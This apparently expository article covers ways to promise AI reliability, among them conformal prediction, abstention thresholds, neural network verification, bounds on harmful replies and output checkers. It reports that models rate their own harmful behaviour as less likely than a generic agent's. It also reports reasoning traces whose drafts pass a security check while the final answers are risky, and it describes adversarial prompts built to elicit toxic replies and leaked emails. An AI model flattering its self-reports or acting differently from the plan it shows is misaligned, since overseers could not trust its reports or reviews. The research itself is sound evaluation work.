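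That last figure is an extrapolation to the least reliable part of the curve. The formula makes success approach 100% as tasks get shorter, but models can fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, as GPT-5.2 did when it multiplied 127 by 82. If 2% of tasks at every length have, say, an ambiguous instruction that always makes the agent fail, its success rate can't exceed 98%, and it has no 99% horizon. A tester who wanted a 99% horizon would have to measure it directly on short tasks.

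Time horizons are good for comparing models and tracking progress. They are less useful for predicting success on a single task, because an estimate based only on length is the same for every two-hour task. Before the agent starts, the user also has to judge how long the task would take a person, and people are often wrong about that.

### Asking the model itself

Using the model itself as the predictor would take the least effort. If it could accurately predict its own errors, a supplier could describe a situation to it and ask how often it would go wrong.

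Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They covered nine sets of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, breaking an agent's rules and answering exam questions correctly, and used 12 model set-ups from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without extra reasoning. To test giving in to pressure, for example, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to estimate those rates and computed the correlation between the estimates and the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

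| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with the exact test questions in view | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", with the questions in view | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B estimated that it would give in 0% of the time for every subject. Seeing the test questions improved models' estimates, but they were no more accurate when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models rated themselves more favourably, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. Larger, newer models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

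The test of correct answers matters most for a performance promise. On that test, models' estimates of their own results, made with the questions in view, had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual results, while the average of other models' results had a correlation of 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in that test was specific to one model, because all the models did worse on the same subjects, so there was little model-specific behavior to predict. By contrast, on one test of whether agents break rules, models differed so much that the average of the others' results didn't help (−0.09), and the model's own estimates were hardly better (0.11).

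These correlations are for rates over groups of questions, but a promise about a single page needs evidence about individual inputs. Models can agree about which subjects are hard and still fail on different questions within them, as the six models did on the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*.

### Learning from other models' records

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of the two would answer a question correctly, without showing them the answer. If a model had private access to its own limits, it should have predicted its own success better than the other model did, but it didn't. In one comparison, Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting its own success, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's.

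Those figures are weak evidence that either model was a good assessor, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and a predictor that always expected success would have done about as well. They are stronger evidence that neither model predicted better than the other. When the predictors could see Llama's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at spotting Llama's errors, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

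If self-knowledge adds so little, an assessor can learn from several models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models together. With the same total amount of training, it was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight predictors that were each trained on a single model's record. It also worked on a larger model that was not among the eight. It was less accurate on questions from a new dataset, but recalibrating it on 5% of the new data made it as accurate as a predictor trained on that dataset. This version reads the model's answer before judging it, so it is a checker, and the model still has to be run first.

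Shared records could help the invoice supplier, which has too few failures for an assessor to learn from. Reader 3.2 made only nine errors, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 and a few rival products might make several hundred between them on the same 3,000 pages. An assessor could learn from those errors which pages tend to cause trouble. The supplier would still have to test the assessor on fresh errors by Reader 3.2, because the other systems' records can't identify pages that only Reader 3.2 misreads.

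## Declining or widening the answer to keep the promise

Reader 3.2 misreads about 2% of scanned invoices, so its supplier can't promise 99% accuracy on scans if the reader must return one balance for every page. The supplier can relax that requirement by letting the reader abstain, which means declining a page and passing it to a clerk, or by letting it return a prediction set, a list of candidate balances that contains the right one with a stated probability. Either way, the customer gets a stronger promise about what the reader returns, but some answers are missing or less specific.

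### Declining doubtful scans

The invoice reader declines every page that scores below a threshold. The score comes from an assessor or from the model's own confidence. Suppose the supplier fixes the threshold before having clerks grade 2,000 fresh scans. The reader would misread 40 of them if it had to answer every time. With the threshold, it accepts 1,400 and misreads five of those. (All the invoice figures in this section are invented.)

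The accepted scans are a random sample from a narrower class, scans that score above the threshold, so the usual binomial bound applies. At 95% confidence, their failure rate is below about 0.75%, so the 99% promise holds for them. Clerks have to read the other 30% of scans. Most of that work is unnecessary, since the reader would have been right on 565 of the 600 scans it declined, but nobody can tell which of those scans the clerks could skip.

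A supplier that hasn't chosen a threshold in advance might try ten on the same 2,000 scans and keep the one that works best. If the supplier ends up with the same threshold and the same five errors, the Bonferroni correction for ten candidates raises the bound to 1.01%, and the promise narrowly fails.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for choosing a setting and certifying it on the same data. For thresholds it works like this:

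1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the test results.
2. For each one, start from the hypothesis that its true failure rate is above the limit. Calculate a p-value, which here is the probability of so few errors if the failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Approve thresholds by a rule that keeps the chance of approving even one bad threshold below a chosen δ, say 5%.
4. Pick any approved threshold, for any reason, such as the fewest declined pages.

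The last step needs no further correction because, with probability 1 − δ, every approved threshold is good. One rule that ensures this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the candidates. Jawad and colleagues use it in their CPS procedure for prompts.

Bonferroni is wasteful here because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same pages. An alternative is fixed-sequence testing. The supplier puts the thresholds in order beforehand, usually from the strictest to the loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. Here are the first six of the ten thresholds, with a limit of 1%:

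| Threshold | Scans accepted | Errors | p-value | Bonferroni (needs 0.5%) | Fixed sequence (needs 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% | Fails | Passes |
| 0.97 | 800 | 1 | 0.29% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 3 | 0.48% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.90 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.54% | Fails | Passes |
| 0.85 | 1,550 | 8 | 2.8% | Fails | Passes |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 13 | 20% | Fails | Fails, so testing stops |

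With the same data, the supplier can answer at most 55% of scans under Bonferroni and 78% under fixed-sequence testing. The second method can use a 5% level for each of the ten thresholds because it approves a bad threshold only if it approves the first bad one in the list, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The order of testing matters, though. If the strictest threshold accepted only 200 scans, it would fail the test even with no errors (the p-value would be 13%), and the procedure would stop without approving any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the list and dividing δ among them.

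One experiment applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,001 thresholds and a limit of 15% errors on accepted images. Another combined declining with widening, on small pictures in ten classes. One threshold set which pictures to decline as unfamiliar, and another set how many classes to list for the rest. The limits were to decline at most 5% of familiar pictures and to leave out the right class at most 1% of the time. With δ set at 10%, the most efficient version broke a limit in 10% of trials, the highest rate allowed. It also declined over 99% of pictures from ImageNet, but those were easy to spot. A credit note that looks almost exactly like an invoice would be a harder test.

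### Returning several answers

Many models can produce a range instead of a single answer, but the range may not contain the true answer the stated share of the time. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) trained regression models to estimate the quality of a long text, with a 95% interval around each estimate. In the example it plots, one model's intervals are overconfident and another's are underconfident. Conformal prediction can correct such ranges using a calibration sample, a set of fresh cases with known answers.

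*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. Suppose the supplier applies it to a batch of difficult scans and wants sets that contain the correct balance 90% of the time. The reader's first choice is right on only 70% of these scans.

1. It chooses a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right balance.
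2. It computes the score for each of 999 calibration pages.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, q.
4. For a new page, it lists every balance whose score would be at most q.

If q is 0.8, the set contains every balance to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives one balance 95% on a clear page, the set contains only that balance. If it gives £1,350.00 a probability of 50% and £1,850.00 a probability of 35% on a smudged page, the set contains both.

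With n calibration pages and a permitted error rate of α, the supplier takes the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 99% target and 999 pages, that is the 990th score. With fewer than 99 pages, the rank for a 99% target exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible balance.

### Why the 90% holds

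The proof requires only that the calibration pages and the new page be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Independent draws from one class are exchangeable because none has a special place in the order.

The 999 calibration scores and the score that the new page's right balance would get make 1,000 scores in total. Because the pages are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 1,000, if we ignore ties. The set contains the right balance exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which means its rank among all 1,000 is 900 or lower. This has probability 900/1,000, or 90%.

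In general the coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer, is

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1),

which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it.

The argument assumes nothing about the model, the score or the kind of page. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the sets would then be random selections of answers, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. The quality of the score affects only the size of the sets, which is what a user notices.

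The same idea extends to partial errors. If the reader had to list every item on an invoice, the supplier might want to limit the average share of items the reader misses. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, picks the setting at which the average loss on the calibration sample is slightly below the limit (9.91% instead of 10% with 1,000 cases). It requires a loss that never rises as the set grows. The failure rate among accepted pages doesn't always move in one direction, because a looser threshold can add a run of correct pages and lower the rate, so thresholds for declining need Learn then Test.

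### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as new pages. Each supplier has only one calibration sample, so the coverage of its sets will be a little above or below 90% for as long as it uses that sample. With 999 calibration pages, the coverage follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. It will usually be between 88% and 92%, and nearly half of all suppliers would end up below 90%.

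A supplier can guard against an unlucky sample by using a higher rank. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the binomial formula for choosing that rank. With 999 pages, taking roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th gives coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee is then the same kind of promise as the certified threshold.

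Under either version, coverage can vary across the class. Suppose the sets contain the right balance on 94% of ordinary scans, which make up 95% of the total, and on 14% of scans with faint print, the other 5%. The overall coverage is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, as promised. But a customer whose printer is running out of ink would get sets that omit the right balance 86% of the time.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. The 95% figure would then be of little use to a young patient, because it depends entirely on accurate ranges for older patients.

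### Why a sample can't promise coverage for each input

The young patient wants a set C(x) whose coverage holds at her own input x:

P(right answer is in C(x), given input x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman (*Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, 2012) proved that no method can guarantee this from a finite sample and still be useful if it must work for every possible distribution of inputs and answers. When the answer is a number, the ranges have infinite expected length. When the answer comes from a fixed list, each entry has a probability of at least 1 − α of being in the set. With 1,000 possible balances and a 90% target, the average set would contain at least 900 of them.

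To see why, imagine a new scan that differs from all 999 calibration pages, and a second world that matches the first except that the right balance is £7,431.20 for this scan and a tiny region of pages around it. A sample of 999 pages would almost never include a page from that region, so it would look the same in both worlds. The method would therefore return the same set in both, and to be valid in the second, that set must nearly always include £7,431.20. The same argument applies to any other amount.

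One of the result's two assumptions is that no single input has a positive probability of turning up. Vovk notes that if an input does recur, a method can calibrate only on earlier cases of that exact input, which might work for a question that thousands of users type word for word. Digital scans technically violate the assumption, because there are only finitely many grids of pixels, but two scans are practically never identical, so the supplier can't use this exception.

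The other is that the method may assume nothing about how answers relate to inputs. If similar inputs have similar answers, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the right coverage for each input as the sample grows. That assumption seems reasonable for blood pressure, but it is a poor fit for invoices, where changing one digit on the page changes the right answer.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker goal, 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the class. A simple way is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. No group of that size can then have an error rate above α, even if it contains every error. To guarantee 90% coverage for every group at least as large as the faint scans, which make up 5% of the class, the supplier would need an overall error rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 99.5% coverage, and correspondingly large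 sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this.

### Coverage by group

The goal is so hard to meet because it covers every group, including groups nobody would think of. It becomes much easier if the supplier names its groups beforehand. The supplier sorts the calibration pages into, say, digital files, clear scans and faint scans, and computes a separate q for each. The proof by ranks then works within each group, so each has 90% coverage. The faint scans get larger sets, and the digital files may get smaller ones.

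Each group needs its own calibration pages, and faint scans are rare. A group needs at least nine pages for a finite threshold at 90%, and several hundred for coverage that doesn't depend heavily on luck. Groups can overlap, since a scan may be both faint and from a particular company. Barber and colleagues handle this by using the largest q of any group the page belongs to. This gives reasonably narrow ranges only if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

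Vovk's version also allows groups based on the correct answer, even though nobody knows that answer when the input arrives. The method tests each candidate answer against the threshold for that answer's group. In his spam filter example, a user can ask for a lower error rate on genuine emails than on spam, because losing a genuine email usually does more harm.

Recent work looks for more flexible compromises of this kind. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one in which the errors have to balance out after weighting each input by a function h(x):

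E[h(x) · (c − (1 − α))] = 0,

where c is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If h is 1 for faint scans and 0 for everything else, this is coverage for faint scans. A smoother h could give more weight to fainter print, without a sharp line between faint and clear. Nobody has got round the original result, though, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimates of an average or a median.

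### Removing claims until the rest are right

A prediction set is awkward for a language model because an open question has an enormous number of possible answers, and a user can't read thousands of them. Some methods avoid this by working on multiple-choice questions. Others give guarantees for each token (a word or part of one), but these don't guarantee that the whole answer is right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the approach of Quach and colleagues, which returns a set of complete outputs.

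Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, widen an answer by making it less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with many more detailed statements, so one readable sentence can stand in for a large prediction set. In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then scores each claim by writing five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain that claim. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

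The researchers set the threshold using a calibration sample in which people have marked each claim as right or wrong. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold at and above which only correct claims remain. If an answer's only false claim appeared in two of the five extra versions, the threshold has to be above two. They then sort these values from lowest to highest and take the usual rank, which is the 41st for 50 answers and an 80% target. By the same proof, at least 80% of the time the new answer contains no false claim.

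They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier work by paid annotators.

| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
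| Mathematics (MATH) | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

Most of the biographies lost about half their claims, so the method reached its target by trimming many answers rather than wiping out a few difficult ones. The biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, kept his newspaper, books and teaching but lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations. The result for John Estes is less satisfactory. GPT-4's original answer listed four people of that name, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist. Every claim in it may be true, but a user asking about the politician is worse off than with the original answer.

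These results are good evidence that the method works at targets of 80% or 90%, but they provide little evidence about 99%. With 50 calibration answers, the highest target the method can meet without deleting everything is about 98%. The realised accuracy also varied with the calibration sample, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points when the researchers calibrated on 25 answers and tested on the other 25. GPT-4 is old now, and a better model would presumably lose less text at the same target because it would make fewer false claims. The loss would still depend on the score, because if false claims appear in all five extra versions, the threshold has to be high enough to delete most of the true claims too.

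The guarantee is also an average over questions, so biographies of obscure people could be much less accurate than those of famous people, as happened with the faint scans. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* reports that later work from 2024 addresses both this dependence on topic and the loss of useful text from overly aggressive filtering, by adapting the threshold to the kind of question and improving the score.

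*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto's score treats each claim independently. This hardly matters in a biography, but in a proof the filter can delete step three and keep step four, which may be true but no longer follows from the remaining steps.

### The system that declines everything

A model that declines every page it is asked to read never misreads one, a prediction set that lists every possible balance always contains the right one, and an empty biography contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, and they warn that the threshold may be high enough to produce one. A sceptic could fairly question the value of guarantees that can be met this way.

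In an even stranger case from Barber and colleagues, a method ignores the page and returns every possible amount 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. It has exactly 90% coverage for each individual input, a guarantee that no useful method can give, but the user learns nothing from it.

So a promise about accepted answers, like one about a narrow class, also has to state how much it covers. The reader accepted 1,400 of the 2,000 scans. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on accepted scans is below about 0.83% and that the reader accepts at least 68% of scans. In place of the acceptance rate, a promise about prediction sets would state the share of sets with a single answer, and one about filtered text would state the share of claims kept.

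The 90% guarantee covers prediction sets as a whole, and the rate can be lower among sets with only one entry. This matters if a system combines the methods by paying automatically whenever the set has one balance and sending the rest to a clerk. If 1,000 sets include 100 that miss the right balance, and 700 of the sets have one entry, all 100 misses could be among those 700, and only 86% of the automatic payments would be right. A supplier that wants to promise something about single answers should use Learn then Test to certify a threshold for them directly.

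Declining is worthwhile if it costs less than the errors it avoids. Out of 10,000 scans, the reader would misread about 200 if it answered them all. With the threshold, it would misread about 25 and pass 3,000 to clerks. If a clerk's reading costs 50p and clerks make no mistakes, avoiding each error costs about £8.60. That is worth paying to prevent a wrong payment of £1,000, but not to prevent an error that someone would have caught the next day anyway.

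That calculation assumes that a declined page can wait, as an invoice can. A car at speed can't wait for a person to judge a doubtful bend, and braking every time it is unsure is also hazardous. In such cases the supplier has to count a refusal as a possible failure and limit how often the model refuses. Learn then Test allows this because it can certify several limits at once, but sometimes no threshold will meet them all. The supplier then needs a better model or a better score, or has to make a weaker promise.

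## Promises that hold for every input

With an average guarantee, the customer still doesn't know how the model will do on the next page. A supplier can try to remove that uncertainty by proving a property of the model, or by surrounding the model with ordinary software that restricts or checks its output. In the second approach, the promise depends on the software, and the model's quality affects only how often the customer gets a useful answer.

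### Interval bounds on a tiny network

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for the whole set. The simplest method pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here is a network with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ + 2.

ReLU, a standard component, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let x₁ be any number from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ any number from −0.1 to 0.1.

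1. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The range for x₁ + x₂ is the same.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0.8, 1.2].
3. The output y is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.2 + 2 = 1.6 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 + 2 = 2.4.

This bound is sound, meaning that none of the infinitely many inputs in the set can give a y outside [1.6, 2.4]. It is also loose, because ReLU has no effect here and y simplifies to 2 − 2x₂, which has a true range of [1.8, 2.2]. The method loses precision because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. For y to reach 1.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first formula and 1.1 in the second.

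A loose bound is enough to prove an easy property, such as "y stays below 2.5", but it can't prove that y never exceeds 2.25, although that is true. The verifier can then branch, which means cutting the set of inputs into pieces and bounding each one separately. Cutting the range of x₁ in half gives a bound of [1.7, 2.3] on each piece. Cutting it into four gives [1.75, 2.25], which completes the proof. Cutting the range of x₂ in half wouldn't help, because the bounds on the two pieces, [1.8, 2.4] and [1.6, 2.2], together still cover the original range. Much of the skill in building a verifier is therefore in choosing where to cut. No amount of cutting can prove that y stays below 2.1, because x₂ = −0.1 gives 2.2, and a good verifier will find that counterexample.

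Better tools carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. In this network, the x₁ terms then cancel and the bound is immediately exact. Formulas are harder to carry through a ReLU when its input z could be negative or positive. If z lies between −1 and 1, the tool can replace the ReLU's bent curve with a straight upper limit, (z + 1)/2, but this can make the bound looser. Or it can treat negative and positive z as separate cases, since the ReLU is a straight line in each. But 50 such ReLUs would give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, so the tool has to rule out most of them many at a time.

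### How large a network the tools can take on

Developers of these tools have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest one, in which 13 tools faced 3,618 questions with time limits. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with branching. These are some of the networks:

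| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice over a range of flight conditions |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | A sensible estimate when some sensor readings change by 5–40% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The same label when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
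| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | The same label when one or more pixels change |

The competition set these problems, but a place in the table doesn't mean that any tool solved them. VGGNet-16 also accounts for only 18 of the questions. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, because most language models have the same basic design. Their proposers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 8 billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times larger. (Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, works on bigger networks, but its certificates are statistical.)

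Even a completed proof has caveats. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could count both as correct. The 2026 rules fixed most of this, but Ladner and colleagues concede that cases at the boundary can still depend on how a computer does the arithmetic. The verifier can also have bugs. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, over two months. In a competition, a rival's counterexample can expose a false proof, but a customer with only one tool has to trust its code.

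Proof works best where an engineer can state the property in terms of the network's own inputs. The collision network's five inputs are physical quantities, so a range of inputs is a range of real situations. An invoice reader, by contrast, receives pixels. A verifier might prove that Reader 3.2 returns the same balance for every page that differs from a given scan by a tiny change in brightness. That would help against deliberate tampering of that kind, but it wouldn't cover a page tilted by 2° or a new template, or show that the balance was right.

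### Why a ball of vectors is a poor class of sentences

For text, it is hard even to define a small change. A network receives a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning. Copying the method for images would mean proving that every point within a small distance of the embedding gets the same label, but most of those points don't correspond to any sentence.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, measured how much this matters. One of their tasks was to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question that new laws may require chatbots to answer truthfully. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each known question. They then calculated the share of cubes for which a verifier could prove that every point got the right label, and the share of new, slightly altered questions that fell inside any of the cubes.

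With cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction, the verifier succeeded on up to 99.6% of them, but the cubes might contain no sentences except the ones they started from. With cubes ten times as wide, up to 48% of the altered questions fell inside, but the verifier succeeded on at most about 5% of the cubes. If a supplier published only the 99.6% figure, its proof would be correct but would cover almost nothing its users type.

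Boxes that follow meaning more closely do better. Casadio and colleagues made several variants of each question by changing letters or words, then drew a box around each group. A stronger verifier then succeeded on up to 66.8% of one type of box, and another type contained up to 47.7% of the altered questions. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because programs made the altered questions with the same sorts of edits that defined the boxes. The proofs also covered only tiny two-layer networks, not the language model that turned the sentences into embeddings for them.

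A region can also include sentences that don't belong in it. When the researchers had a language model rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If that sentence's embedding falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

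### Bounds on what one prompt can produce

Some researchers working on language models fix a single prompt instead of trying to cover a range of inputs. The uncertainty then comes from the model's random choice of words. In principle, they could calculate the probability that a reply meets a requirement by listing every possible reply, multiplying the token probabilities in each, and adding up the results for the replies that meet the requirement. There are far too many replies to list, so the methods explore some of them and keep track of what they have left out.

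Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a verifier that does this from both sides. It builds a tree of partial replies. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished one and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, a fixed program called an oracle passes or fails it. At any moment,

lower bound = total probability of the replies that passed,
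upper bound = 1 − total probability of the replies that failed.

Suppose the replies that passed have a total probability of 80%, those that failed have 5%, and those BEAVER has not yet resolved have 15%. The chance that the model meets the requirement is between 80% and 95%, with no confidence level attached. If the next few steps show that another 12% pass, the range narrows to 92–95%. The user can stop at any point and still have a true bound. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that taking the most probable branch first resolves every reply above a chosen probability in the fewest possible runs of the model.

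They tested five open models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most of the prompts came with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers called a prompt safe if its replies had at least a 90% chance of passing, and risky if they had less. On the toxicity task, where a classifier served as the oracle, the results included:

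| Model | Average chance of a non-toxic reply | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68–91% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3–32% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2–24% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on another. Qwen3 4B was the safest of the five models on toxicity, but it was risky on 103 of the 300 code-completion prompts.

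BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a verifier based on sampling, but that verifier also had to be certain, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the replies it had drawn. Testing is much easier if 95% confidence is enough. If seven out of ten sampled replies are toxic, the Clopper–Pearson method puts the chance of a toxic reply above 39% at that confidence level. Ten replies of at most 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged about 595 runs per prompt on Gemma. BEAVER's certainty is more valuable when the chance of a toxic reply is close to the threshold for calling a prompt risky, because sampling would then need many more replies.

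Its bounds are also too wide for a strict promise. For Gemma, the lower and upper bounds were 29 percentage points apart on average, even with replies of at most 32 tokens. Longer replies have more branches and leave more probability unresolved. The method needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The results hold only for sampling at temperature 1, so a model run at another temperature needs its own bounds.

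Wadhwa and colleagues also bounded the share of risky prompts in a collection by sampling prompts at random and applying the Clopper–Pearson method to the number that were risky. For all five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task had more than a 10% chance of drawing out a leaked email address. The bound for each prompt is certain, but the 42% is statistical and applies only to prompts from the same collection.

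They had to make a similar compromise for reasoning models, whose reasoning is far too long to enumerate. They sampled 50 reasoning traces for each prompt and computed bounds only for the answer that followed each one. On the coding task, the reasoning often contained a draft that passed the security check. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky after 22% of those drafts for one model and 49% for the other. In those cases, anyone who read and approved the model's plan would have missed the problem.

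In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues look for much rarer failures. They bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. Their method searches the same kind of tree, but favours branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful replies. This is only a rule of thumb, but the lower bound is still certain because it adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies found, and any that were missed could only raise the total.

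The search was limited to about 1,000 tokens per test. In one test, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B received a dangerous request at temperature 1 and sampled only from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same token limit found no harmful replies, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from zero to 5%. The search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a milder request, the proven minimum was about 2 in 100 trillion and the statistical maximum was around 26%.

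The true probability could be anywhere in those wide ranges. A lower bound can show that a harmful reply is possible but not that a model is safe, and the paper's upper bounds are only statistical. In several tests the oracle was a short list of forbidden terms, so it would count a refusal that mentioned one of them as harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on their prompts, with the same budget as BEAVER. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did and, as expected, none as safe.

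BEAVER could still improve an ordinary test. If Reader 3.2 ran at temperature 1 and its supplier had access to the token probabilities, the supplier could put tight limits on f(x), the chance of failure, for each test page instead of sampling one output. This would be feasible because a balance is only about ten tokens long. It wouldn't work for a new page, because the oracle needs the correct balance, which nobody has.

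### Restricting what the model can write

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer for every input. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits a formal grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. If the grammar requires a balance to be a pound sign, some digits, a decimal point and two more digits, the model can only write a digit after "£1250." The output will fit the grammar even if the model is poor or the input is unusual, unless a length limit cuts the answer off.

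However, the guarantee covers only the format, because £1850.00 fits the grammar as well as £1350.00 does. The grammar can even make the content worse. If a page is illegible and the model would have written "can't read the total", a grammar that allows only amounts forces it to invent one. The supplier should include a way to decline in the grammar.

Masking tokens one at a time can also distort the probabilities of the model's answers. Suppose the model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Every answer that starts with B fits the grammar, but only one in 90 of those that start with A does. If the supplier generated whole answers and threw out the invalid ones, 10 out of every 11 that remained would start with B. With masking, the program allows A because it can still lead to a valid answer. The model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and then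 has to finish with a continuation to which it had given a very low probability.

Restrictions like these protect a user only while someone else controls the software. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove them, which is one reason to verify the model itself.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

A checker examines each finished answer and either releases or rejects it. If it never releases a wrong answer, its guarantee holds for every input. For a sorting task, a short program can check each output against the full specification. A language model that is wrong half the time could then do the sorting, because the user would only see correctly sorted lists. Verifying those few lines of code is far easier than verifying the model.

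Proof assistants extend this to mathematics and software. In a system such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It rejects an invalid step whether a mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended. For example, a model asked to prove that a payment program is correct might instead prove that the program always stops.

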